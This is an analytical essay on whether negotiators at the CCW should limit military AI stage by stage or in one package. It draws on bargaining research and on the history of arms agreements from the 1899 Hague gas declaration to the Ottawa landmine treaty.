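Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, noted that most well-publicised proposals to link issues came from countries trying to extend their power from one area to another. They wrote that countries may also link issues because both sides can gain from the exchange, as in ordinary trade.

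In the original table for the invented states, the full package gives (3, 8) and authorization alone gives (2, 2), so both states gain by moving to the package. If the execution commitment reduced A's payoff by 4 instead of 2, the package would give A only 1, which is better than nothing but worse than authorization alone. A would then accept the package only if B refused to sign the authorization commitment by itself. B would be gaining leverage by threatening to withhold a commitment that both states want, and A might not believe the threat, since B would lose 2 by carrying it out.

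James Sebenius, an American negotiation scholar, extended the idea in his 1983 article "Negotiation Arithmetic", where he treats issues and parties as things negotiators can add or remove. Suppose a third state, C, would lose 1 from the full package and has a veto. B could offer C something from outside the talks, such as help with air defence, that is worth 2 to C and lowers B's payoff by 1. The payoffs are then (3, 7, 1), and all three accept. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, point out that both Sebenius and Tollison and Willett also stressed the drawbacks of this method. Each added issue brings more experts, ministries and arguments.

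The best theoretical case for dividing an issue comes from *The Focusing Effect in Negotiations* (Canidio and Karle, 2021), which models two negotiators who give too much weight to whichever issues stand out. If their judgments are distorted differently and one issue is very important, they may leave out a smaller issue that would benefit both, or include one that benefits neither. A preliminary agreement can help such negotiators, and the paper uses the Panama Canal as an example. In Geneva, a dispute over whether machines may kill could easily distract delegations from a useful limit on search areas, and separate talks would keep that limit from being overlooked.

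Splitting the subject also means negotiating the order in which to take up the issues, and that order matters. Chaim Fershtman's *The Importance of the Agenda in Bargaining* (1990) contains a model in which each side prefers to start with the issue that matters least to itself and most to its opponent. If one state cared mainly about targeting software and its opponent mainly about abort switches, the first would want to begin with abort switches and the second with targeting software.

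In *The Game of Negotiations*, a model of two issues and incomplete information, the best order depends on when agreements take effect. The parties settle easy issues first if each agreement takes effect at once. They begin with large issues if nothing takes effect until everything is settled, as under the rule that governed the rolling text. All parties in the model prefer agreements that take effect as they are reached, which favours separate commitments. *On efficient procedures for multi-issue negotiation*, however, finds that a package deal is best for both negotiators in a model where neither knows the other's deadline. The two results are compatible because parties who can trade across issues gain from a package, while those who will settle issues one at a time anyway have no reason to delay the benefits.

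### Linkage between real governments

Many package deals in diplomatic history have succeeded, but it's hard to tell how much linking the issues contributed. President Nixon persuaded Japan to limit its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which American forces still occupied. Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea threatened the same American industry, and Nixon had similar leverage over them. Yet he and Henry Kissinger, then his national security adviser, refused to link trade to security in those talks. Governments presumably link issues where they expect it to work, so a collection of famous linkages will make the method look better than it is.

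The political scientist Paul Poast dealt with part of this problem in *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012) by including negotiations that failed. He compared attempts to form European alliances between 1860 and 1945, and found that offers of trade concessions made agreement substantially more likely. This is probably the most relevant observational result, since it concerns whether governments reach agreements on security. But most alliances involve only a few states that want to fight on the same side.

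The closest large example is the third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982 and had more participants than the CCW has parties. Naval powers wanted free passage through straits, and coastal states wanted control over fish and minerals far from their shores. The conference put these and many other demands into one convention, which 130 states voted for and four against. The United States voted against it because it objected to the rules on mining the deep seabed. Logrolling produced a treaty, but an objection to one part was enough to keep a powerful state out, much as the more burdensome execution commitment kept A out.

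### When one limit changes the value of another

The analysis so far assumes that each commitment has the same value whatever else the states adopt. Bochet and colleagues made the same assumption in their experiment, where they added up the values of the items traded. But the stages of a decision to use force are linked, because what happens at one stage affects what a limit at another can achieve. These links are substantive, a type that Druckman and Wagner, in their 2021 review *The Role of Issues in Negotiation*, distinguish from the tactical links negotiators make for advantage. Warsitzka (2020), in a dissertation on negotiation, treats such interdependence as a source of complexity separate from the number of issues.

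Two commitments can depend on each other. Human approval may protect civilians only if somebody has also checked the evidence about the target. Suppose that authorization is worth 2 to each state if they also adopt the targeting commitment, but −1 to each if they don't, because officers would then delay strikes without improving them. Every commitment now has at least one opponent, so none passes on its own, but the full package still gives (3, 8). Negotiators who tested each commitment separately would wrongly conclude that no agreement was possible.

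Displacement is one reason why commitments may depend on each other. If a promise about approval leads B to shift more of its decisions to targeting software, A gains less from that promise than it expected. Limiting the software as well restores the promise's value to A.

Commitments can also overlap. If a supervisor can see the target and abort the strike until the last moment, separate approval beforehand may add little. Suppose that adopting both authorization and execution reduces each state's gain by 2. The full package then gives the states (1, 6), the same as they would get without authorization. Including authorization adds nothing to either state's gain, but it still takes time to negotiate and may lose votes in a parliament.

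States can handle both problems without negotiating everything at once. They could negotiate closely related stages together and make one promise conditional on another. For example, a treaty on human approval might take effect only when its parties have also accepted a minimum check on targets. To use conditional promises, someone must still work out which limits depend on which, and the armies that know most about this have reasons to keep that knowledge secret.

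### From small groups to 128 governments

Some of these findings carry over to the CCW better than others. Logrolling can work with any number of parties, so long as they value the issues differently. The threshold of about three issues comes from studies of people, often students, working in their heads, so it may not apply to delegations with lawyers, written drafts and years to negotiate. The effect sizes do not carry over at all, because only a handful of the negotiations in the research that Yao and colleagues pooled involved more than two sides.

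Delegates also have less freedom than laboratory volunteers. They act on instructions, and a delegate who sees a good trade may need several ministries to approve it. De Dreu (2014), in *Negotiating Deals and Settling Conflict Can Create Value for Both Sides*, lists pressure from constituents and unequal power among the obstacles that often keep people from finding valuable deals. Mannix and colleagues found that people with better alternatives to an agreement earned more individually. In Geneva, governments content with existing law have the best alternatives, so they can expect to do well under either kind of agenda.

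Consensus among 128 parties differs from unanimity among three mainly because many more parties can object. Suppose each party had an independent 1% chance of objecting to any one commitment. All 128 would accept a given commitment about 28% of the time. With four separate commitments, at least one would pass about 73% of the time. A package of all four that any single objection could stop would pass less than 1% of the time.

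This calculation is the most favorable case for Fisher's argument, and it depends on two assumptions that are rare in laboratory research. The first is that concessions on other points can't win over objectors. If they could, the package would be much more likely to win agreement. But concessions may not satisfy a government that objects on principle or whose delegates have no authority to trade. The second assumption is that objections are random. Only five states opposed negotiations in the October 2026 vote, and if the same few object to every commitment, dividing the subject gains nothing. *Majority and Minority Influence in Group Negotiation* (Ten Velden, Beersma and De Dreu, 2007) studied this kind of group, in which most members want one thing and a minority can block it.

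Dividing the issue helps most when governments object to different stages and cannot compensate each other, provided there is at least one commitment that no government objects to. Packages help most when governments rank the stages differently and can trade concessions. It is not known which situation describes the CCW, because delegations have argued over words that cover several stages at once and have never had to rank limits on each stage.

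The chair could find out by asking every delegation, in confidence, to divide 100 points among the four commitments, mark any it would refuse whatever it was offered in return, and say which limits it would accept only together. A simulation could then use those answers, with serving diplomats and officers playing at least a dozen governments, each with a veto. In some sessions, the players would settle each commitment for good before moving on. In others, they would decide on all four together or negotiate packages that stayed open until the end. The organisers would need to count how often the players agreed on anything, as well as assess how valuable the agreements were. If separate talks produced agreements where packages produced none, and those agreements required at least some players to change their plans, the results would support Fisher's advice, which now lacks such evidence.

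## Did arms competition move to what partial agreements left out?

A narrow agreement that wins consensus may still achieve little if the parties shift their competition to what it leaves out. Historians can look for this shift after past arms agreements by counting ships and warheads. But growth in weapons that an agreement left out is evidence of a shift only if it exceeds what the parties would have built anyway, which historians have to estimate from earlier plans.

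### Gas shells and gas cylinders

At The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread suffocating or harmful gases. The declaration (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*) bound them only in wars among themselves, and it stopped applying if a state outside the declaration joined either side. It did not cover gas released in other ways, or shells that also had another purpose.

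Germany used both gaps early in 1915. In January its artillery fired at Russian troops with shells that contained an irritant liquid and an explosive charge, so spreading gas was arguably not their sole object. On 22 April, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German soldiers opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines. Defenders of the attack argued that a cylinder is not a projectile.

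The declaration's wording was probably more an excuse for Germany's use of gas cylinders than the cause of it, even though the choice looks like displacement. The German army was short of shells, and cylinders could release much more gas at once. Britain also used cylinders at Loos in September, and by 1916 both sides were firing shells filled with lethal gas, which the declaration plainly forbade. If respect for the declaration had led Germany to choose cylinders, it should also have kept Germany from firing gas shells a year later.

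Broader bans already existed, but they did not prevent gas attacks either. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, the declaration applied older customary bans on poison and unnecessary suffering to one particular weapon. The Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 also contained those general bans. Lawyers could argue over whether a chlorine cloud was poison, but the declaration had not replaced the general bans. Armies stuck in trenches wanted a way through so badly that neither the declaration nor the general bans stopped them.

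### Battleships and cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a better test because it made its parties give up ships they were building. According to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the treaty limited replacement battleships and battlecruisers to a total of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Aircraft carriers had separate limits.

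Other warships, in practice mainly cruisers, could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, explains that Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted. The dispute grew so heated that the negotiators dropped all limits on the number and total tonnage of these ships. They also left submarines unrestricted after France opposed a British proposal to ban them.

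The size limit, based on Britain's existing Hawkins class, soon became the standard size for new cruisers. By 1930 Britain and Australia had built or begun 15 cruisers with 8-inch guns and Japan had built or begun 12, most of them at or near 10,000 tons. The U.S. Congress authorised eight in 1924 and 15 more in 1929. Britain had insisted on unlimited numbers but could not afford 70 ships of this size. It therefore sought lower size limits at conferences in Geneva in 1927 and London in 1930, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site.

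The London treaty of 1930 finally limited the cruiser fleets of Britain, Japan and the United States. Britain could have 15 heavy cruisers and Japan 12, as many as they had already built or begun, while the United States could have 18. France and Italy did not accept the cruiser limits. The treaty classed a cruiser as heavy if its guns were larger than 6.1 inches, so Japan designed the Mogami class, large "light" cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each. Japan replaced those guns with 8-inch ones at the end of the decade, after leaving the treaties. The negotiators had also tried to stop navies from building something close to a heavy cruiser and calling it a carrier. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* bars aircraft carriers of 10,000 tons or less from mounting guns above 6.1 inches.

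The Washington treaty caused some of the cruiser building, but probably not most of it. Britain already wanted 70 cruisers before the conference met, and the American navy had few modern ones. The treaty seems to have affected the size of cruisers more than their number, since no navy wanted cruisers weaker than those its rivals could build. It also freed shipyards and money that would have gone to battleships.

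Some of the competition moved to cruisers, but they did not cancel out the limit on battleships either. The 18 heavy cruisers the United States was allowed in 1930 totaled 180,000 tons, about a third of its battleship allowance, and a heavy cruiser was unlikely to beat a battleship.

### Missile launchers and warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). For five years, it froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles (silos on land and tubes on submarines). According to The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), the United States had 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618, including those under construction. Either side could add submarine launchers only by dismantling older launchers, up to a total of 710 for the United States and 950 for the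 Soviet Union. Both could install better missiles as long as they did not enlarge the silos by more than 10–15%.

The agreement did not limit warheads, and engineers had recently learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs). Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Smith proposed banning MIRVs, but President Nixon and Henry Kissinger rejected the proposal because they hoped to keep an American lead (Kieninger, 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*).

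American land-based missiles carried 1,096 warheads in 1969, 1,726 at the end of 1972 and 2,251 in 1977, according to the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* by the NRDC, an American environmental group. More than half of the increase came before the end of 1972, when the agreement had been in force for only three months. President Johnson had authorised the MIRV programme in January 1965, and the first test took place in August 1968. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes from the month the agreement was signed, states that MIRVs would roughly double the warheads on Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. It adds that the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers, so the freeze on silos did not stop it from building anything it had intended to build.

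The Soviet arsenal grew later. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) estimates that the Soviet Union had 2,550 strategic warheads in 1972, including those on bombers. It began to deploy MIRVs in 1974, and the total reached 4,518 in 1977 and 9,997 in 1985. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes this increase as central to Soviet modernization and attributes it to MIRVs, which the 1972 agreement did not restrict.

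The Soviet build-up looks more like displacement, but it too was probably coming anyway. In 1969 the American arms control agency predicted that the Soviet Union could have eight warheads on each of its largest missiles by 1978. The American lead in MIRVs also gave Soviet planners a reason to build their own, with or without a freeze. Kieninger argues that the agreement spurred the arms race, but there is stronger evidence that it channelled the competition into warheads. Once the number of silos was fixed, adding warheads was one of the main ways left to expand a missile force.

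Negotiators had considered warheads. The Department of Defense's official history explains that the United States accepted a lower ceiling on launchers because it had better technology and more warheads. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where he thought the United States had a significant advantage. He underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would catch up.

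The agreement also left out missiles on mobile launchers, but the Soviet Union did not deploy these in large numbers until the 1980s, so an omission does not always cause immediate growth. The freeze may also have kept the build-up of warheads smaller than it would otherwise have been, because once a missile could carry several warheads, each extra silo would have added more of them than before.

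### Nuclear weapons on the seabed

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 is the best-known partial agreement of that period that did not obviously shift arms competition to what it left out. It bans its parties from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. According to *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union first proposed a ban on all military uses. The United States refused because it relied on devices fixed to the seabed to track submarines. The two governments then agreed on the narrower ban, and the UN General Assembly approved it by 104 votes to 2, with two abstentions.

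Review conferences in 1977, 1983 and 1989 all judged the treaty effective. It was also easy to keep, because the arms competition had settled on a better weapon, the missile submarine, before the treaty existed. Submarines could move and hide, whereas American officials argued that a missile base on the ocean floor would be large, elaborate and difficult to conceal. The first American submarine with nuclear ballistic missiles had gone on patrol in 1960, and by 1972 the United States had 656 launchers on 41 such submarines.

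The treaty is therefore weak evidence that a narrow limit can restrain a state that wants to do what it forbids. It supports the more modest claim that negotiators can easily rule out an option before anyone has invested in it. It also shows how to narrow a proposal until nobody important objects, which supporters of stage-specific commitments hope to do.

### Whether states keep only easy promises

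In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that states' good record of keeping agreements reflects which agreements they choose to make, much as a school orchestra can avoid mistakes by choosing easy pieces. They were answering scholars who had observed that states mostly keep their agreements without any threat of punishment, and who blamed most breaches on unclear wording, limited capacity or changed circumstances.

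They define an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements offer larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. In their numerical example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat to end it permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

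SALT I fits this argument. Downs and colleagues judge it shallow because it froze launchers at existing levels but let submarine launchers increase, and did little to restrict improvements. They list the Seabed Treaty among American agreements without discussing it, but it was even shallower by their definition.

Downs and colleagues describe the Washington treaty as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and also the one with the most compliance problems. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by about 20%. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The United States justified the extra 3,000 tons by a clause allowing added protection against air and submarine attack. Downs and colleagues also cite the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which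 was 95% heavier than announced, but Japan had left the treaty before it began building the ship. Unclear treaty wording does not, however, explain why the Japanese and Italian navies lied about the size of their cruisers.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the 1991 START treaty are harder to fit to this argument, because they required deep cuts and had no provisions for punishment. START required cutting about 40% of the warheads it covered. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier arms production is a poor guide to what it would have built without the treaties. That is reasonable, but the argument then depends heavily on a guess about what would have happened, and a critic could use such a guess to call any treaty shallow once states have kept it.

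Two complaints about narrow agreements, that they are trivial and that they displace the activity they restrict, also depend on depth. A limit that doesn't restrict what a state plans to do gives it no reason to shift its efforts elsewhere. The freeze on silos could hardly have pushed the United States into MIRVs, because the United States wasn't planning more silos. The battleship limit did restrict navies, and they looked for other ships to build. The same commitment can therefore be trivial for one army and cause displacement in another.

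### When the competition moved

Three conditions seem to affect whether arms competition moved to what an agreement left out: how close a substitute the parties had, how much they wanted what the agreement restricted, and whether it defined the limit by a technical feature.

| Agreement | Substitute | Motive | Feature that defined the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration, 1899 | Gas from cylinders, at least as effective in 1915 | Very strong, in a deadlocked war | A projectile used solely for gas |
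| Washington treaty, 1922 | Large cruisers, much weaker than battleships | Strong, especially for protecting distant trade and colonies | Tonnage and gun size |
| SALT I, 1972 | More warheads per missile, already tested | Strong on both sides | The launcher |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Missile submarines, already better | Weak | Weapons fixed to the seabed |

Arms competition moves to what an agreement leaves out only if a party would otherwise have done more of what the agreement restricts and can get much of the same benefit elsewhere. Both conditions held for nuclear testing after the Partial Test Ban of 1963, and testing continued underground. A close substitute is not enough by itself. Submarines were an excellent substitute for seabed missiles, so nobody had much interest in what the seabed treaty prohibited.

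Governments often would not have agreed without the omissions. Britain would not limit cruisers, Nixon would not give up MIRVs, and the United States would not remove its listening devices from the seabed. Leaving out what a government refuses to limit may win its signature, but it also leaves that government free to do what it most wants to do. If states accept commitments about single stages because the important uses of AI lie elsewhere, those uses are the ones that will grow.

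Limits defined by technical features encourage designers to build up to the limit or find a way around it, as they did with the treaty cruisers and the Mogami class. But some technical limits work well. For more than twenty years, oil tankers discharged far more oil at sea than international rules allowed. From 1978 the rules required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and Downs and colleagues report that compliance became almost perfect. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The separate tanks also kept ballast water away from the oil, so meeting the requirement reduced the oily water a ship had to discharge, whereas counting missile silos did not limit destructive power in the same way.

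These four agreements cannot show how common displacement is. Historians remember the Washington treaty and SALT I partly because competition moved to cruisers and warheads, so a fair estimate would need a full list of partial agreements, including forgotten ones.

### Ways around the sample commitments

An army that wanted to keep the four sample commitments while giving up as little as possible would have a different way around each one.

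| Commitment | Easiest way around it | Cost to the army |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: automated sensors nominate only vehicles, within a fixed area and period | Software displays the movements of people or phones, and an analyst does the nominating | Analysts' time |
| Targeting: a trained person confirms each target | Software prepares the evidence and the analyst looks at it for a few seconds | Some delay on every target |
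| Authorization: a commander approves each strike | Software finds, checks and ranks targets before the commander sees them | Very little |
| Execution: a person can watch and abort while the weapon can still turn away | The army uses a weapon that cannot turn away after launch | The chance to correct a mistake or save a munition |

A promise to limit AI in authorization would leave the closest substitute, because armies already use software that recommends targets and would not need a new weapon. They would also have a strong motive to use that software more, since an army that can examine more targets in less time may destroy rocket launchers before they drive off. In both respects, the promise resembles the freeze on missile launchers, which the United States signed after it had tested and deployed missiles with several warheads.

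Adding the targeting commitment would make this route harder, because a person would have to examine the evidence for each vehicle. The army could respond by giving that person less time or showing only the evidence that supports the software's recommendation. This would be hollow compliance more than displacement, and would need a different remedy, such as a minimum review time or a right to see the original images.

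The execution commitment has the same kind of defect as the Washington treaty's tonnage limit. It applies only while the weapon can turn away, so a manufacturer could avoid most of it by building a weapon that can't. An army that bought such a weapon would lose the ability to divert it, which would matter more if civilians often appear near its targets, but an army that expects jamming might accept the loss. Negotiators could close this gap by requiring weapons that choose their own targets to remain recallable until a stated number of seconds before impact, but that would make the commitment harder for the same army to agree to.

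An army could easily evade the sensing commitment while formally complying, because compliance depends on who counts as having nominated the target. But if its software had been flagging thousands of people a day, the army would need many more analysts to nominate them by hand, so the limit might still reduce the number of people targeted. The army could avoid even that extra work if analysts simply copied the names from the screen.

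### Why stages differ from weapons

These treaties restricted weapons, parts of weapons, ways of delivering gas or places to put bombs, and none divided the decision to use force into stages. A navy limited in battleships could send a cruiser instead, so one weapon could completely replace another in a task. The stages of a decision follow one another, so sensing cannot replace authorization. If a state promises that a commander will approve each strike, every strike still requires that approval, even if software does nearly all the earlier work.

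SALT I is the closest comparison, since launchers and warheads are parts of the same weapon. The freeze on launchers held, but each launch could destroy more targets as missiles carried more warheads. Similarly, each commander could approve more strikes as software supplied more recommendations. The analogy helps predict where competition would move, but not how much of it would move, because commanders can reject recommendations.

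The comparison may also understate how quickly competition can move to what an agreement leaves out. Cruisers took years to build, and the Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVs two years after signing the agreement, but an update can change targeting software overnight. Rival governments could also count the cruisers in a harbour, while they have no comparable way to count the judgments that have passed from an analyst to a program.

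## Did partial agreements lead to fuller ones?

The gaps in a partial agreement matter less if the parties soon close them. Supporters of stage-by-stage talks expect a first agreement to make the next one easier, while supporters of a single rule on human control fear that a first agreement will reduce the pressure to agree on further limits.

### Nuclear tests

The Soviet Union and the United States at first each tied a nuclear test ban to something the other could not accept. The Soviet Union first proposed a ban in May 1955, as part of a disarmament plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, call the plan a clear nonstarter for the United States, which had promised to defend Western Europe. President Eisenhower endorsed a test ban in 1957, but only together with international inspections and a halt to the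 production of nuclear material for weapons. The Soviet government refused because it thought inspectors would be spies.

Negotiators separated the test ban from these packages in 1958. A conference of experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect cheating, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped full-scale testing for nearly three years while they negotiated. The talks then stalled over inspections. In September 1961 President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests only, which other countries could detect without inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had just resumed testing, said it would accept only a complete ban.

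The Soviet Union changed its position in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. Nikita Khrushchev withdrew an earlier offer of two or three inspections but accepted a ban that needed none. Negotiators in Moscow then took ten days to finish the Partial Test Ban, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This is good evidence that dividing an issue can produce a treaty after a package has failed. But a very similar offer had failed in 1961, so dividing the issue worked only once both governments wanted an agreement.

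Kennedy needed the support of his military chiefs to get the treaty through the Senate. According to Kimball and Boese, he won it by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The promises that helped secure the first agreement also made the next one harder to reach, because the laboratories now had a larger programme to defend.

Nuclear powers carried out 1,518 underground tests between 1945 and September 1996, according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. Roughly nine in ten came after the 1963 treaty. The Soviet Union had tested underground only twice before signing it and did so nearly 500 times afterwards. France and China did not sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

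The treaty also weakened the campaign for a complete ban. People had protested mainly about radioactive fallout, and most of the fallout stopped. Kimball and Boese write that this unexpectedly reduced both public pressure and government action. The treaty's preamble committed the parties to continue negotiating towards an end to all tests, but the next limit took eleven years. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Arguments about Soviet cheating then held up the 1974 treaty in the US Senate, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts, and it did not enter into force until 1990.

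Other countries tried to turn the partial test ban into a full one. Enough of them requested an amendment conference that one met in January 1991. But every amendment needed the consent of the three original parties, and the State Department's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains that the United States told the participants it would block any change. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could face a similar veto at a conference under Article 8 of the CCW.

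The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996, 33 years after the partial ban. Its negotiators in Geneva needed consensus and did not reach it. The UN General Assembly then adopted the text by a vote on 10 September, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international federation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons. The vote got around the veto in Geneva, but any of 44 named states can still keep the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it.

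By September 2026, 188 countries had signed the nuclear test ban treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It still lacks ratification from nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it before it takes effect, including the United States and China, as well as Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered new American tests, but none had taken place eleven months later.

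Because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) is not in force, nobody can demand an inspection on short notice. The United States has accused China of conducting a very small test in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the seismic data as inconclusive and points out that inspections might have helped to detect or deter such a test. The disagreement over inspections that limited the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty therefore continues.

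It is harder to say whether the partial ban delayed the full one. On the first day of the Moscow talks, Khrushchev ruled out even a single inspection, so the negotiators could not have reached a complete ban that month. They may have given up a better chance later in the decade, since protests about fallout would have continued without the partial ban. But if atmospheric tests had also continued in the meantime, they would have exposed many more people to radiation.

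### Biological weapons before chemical ones

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries make and store them. In July 1968 the British MP Tam Dalyell asked his government to explore a treaty on both that would resemble the nuclear test ban (Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, 1968). Britain instead proposed dealing with biological weapons separately, in a working paper that Fred Mulley, the minister responsible for disarmament, presented on 6 August (CBW Events, *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*).

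Biological weapons were easier to reach agreement on than chemical weapons, because armies had used poison gas on a large scale and still kept large stocks of it, whereas germs act slowly and can infect the side that releases them. The British government presented the separation of the two as temporary. It called its July 1969 draft treaty on biological weapons "a significant step" towards eliminating both kinds of weapon, according to Hansard's *Chemical and biological warfare*.

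Not everyone believed that the second step would follow. In December 1968, a staff member at the International Institute for Peace and Conflict Research (1968), now called SIPRI, wrote to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against these weapons. The writer noted that Britain's own Ministry of Defence strongly opposed Mulley's initiative. The United States wanted to postpone drafting until a working group had studied verification. The writer suspected that it was either playing for time, so that everyone would forget the subject, or trying to get other countries used to treating the two kinds of weapon separately.

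The writer wanted to keep chemical and biological weapons in the same negotiations as long as there was any chance that the United States would accept a broad ban on using gas first, including non-lethal gases. American forces were using tear gas in Vietnam at the time. Governments that feared the same loss of leverage also opposed separating the two. In August 1970, twelve non-aligned members of the Geneva disarmament committee wrote that negotiators should continue to deal with both kinds of weapon together.

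President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons unilaterally in November 1969. The Swedish delegate Alva Myrdal observed that he had asked for neither reciprocity nor verification, according to the records of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a joint ban in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. The convention required little new of the United States, so for that country it was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense.

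As a concession to those who had wanted a joint ban, Article IX of the convention obliges its parties to continue negotiating in good faith towards an early ban on chemical weapons. That ban took another 21 years. In 1982, after the United States had decided to produce a new type of chemical weapon, the prospects of a treaty had "receded further than ever", according to a newsletter from the scientists' organisation Pugwash (1982).

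Prospects for a global treaty improved as the Cold War ended. In 1990 the two superpowers agreed to cut their chemical stockpiles to 5,000 tonnes each by 2002, which SIPRI took as a sign that it was time for a global treaty. Iraq's gas attacks on Iran and on its own Kurdish population in the 1980s had also made the danger harder to ignore. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. SIPRI (1997) called it the most comprehensive disarmament treaty ever negotiated.

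The first convention did help with the second in one respect. The 1972 text bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, rather than listing forbidden germs, so it also covers agents that nobody had discovered yet. The drafters of the chemical convention used the same method for toxic chemicals, many of which have ordinary industrial uses. This is the best example in these cases of negotiators taking a working definition from an earlier agreement. The duty to negotiate probably helped keep chemical weapons on the agenda in Geneva, but it can hardly explain why governments reached agreement in 1993 but not in 1982.

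### The secret Soviet programme

Soon after signing the 1972 convention, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it operated inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise until after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and a team led by Meselson traced the deaths to the plant.

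During most of this period, Soviet diplomats were negotiating the chemical convention while the Soviet Union, where compliance mattered most, was violating the first agreement. To outsiders, the sequence still looked like the success Britain had promised, with one agreement in force and the next under negotiation. Diplomats can build on an agreement by relying on what governments say about their own conduct, so progress from one treaty to the next is poor evidence that governments are complying with the first.

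The 1968 letter expressed hope for bans without a verification system in the main agreement, on the grounds that safeguards "a lot less than perfect" might still be adequate. Such safeguards were not adequate for biological weapons. Negotiating chemical and biological weapons separately probably did not cause this problem, because a joint treaty without inspectors would have been just as easy to break. The chemical convention provided for inspectors, but the biological one still has none. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for it, and the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

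### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol on blinding laser weapons. It bans using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye, whether blinding is their only combat function or one of several. Giving a weapon a second purpose therefore does not exempt it from the ban, as it could under the 1899 declaration on gas shells.

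The protocol also does not cover lasers that dazzle people temporarily, lasers aimed at cameras and gunsights, or range-finding lasers that blind someone by accident. In the 31 years since, states have not extended it to any of these. But armies have not made blinding lasers a regular weapon, so there has been little public demand for a fuller agreement. The lack of a fuller agreement does not mean that a narrow rule failed if the rule covers most of what people feared.

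### Landmines

The CCW's revised protocol on mines, adopted in May 1996, required all anti-personnel mines to be detectable. Those laid outside marked and guarded areas also had to destroy or deactivate themselves. Armies could still lay anti-personnel mines, and mines already in the ground would go on killing farmers and children. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) attributes these modest limits to the consensus rule, under which the countries that used mines most had to agree to any restriction.

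Campaigners and a group of small and medium-sized countries responded by leaving the forum. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban, and 122 of them did. The Ottawa Treaty forbids its parties to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' annual report, credits 94 countries with destroying more than 55 million stored mines, according to Global Rift. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

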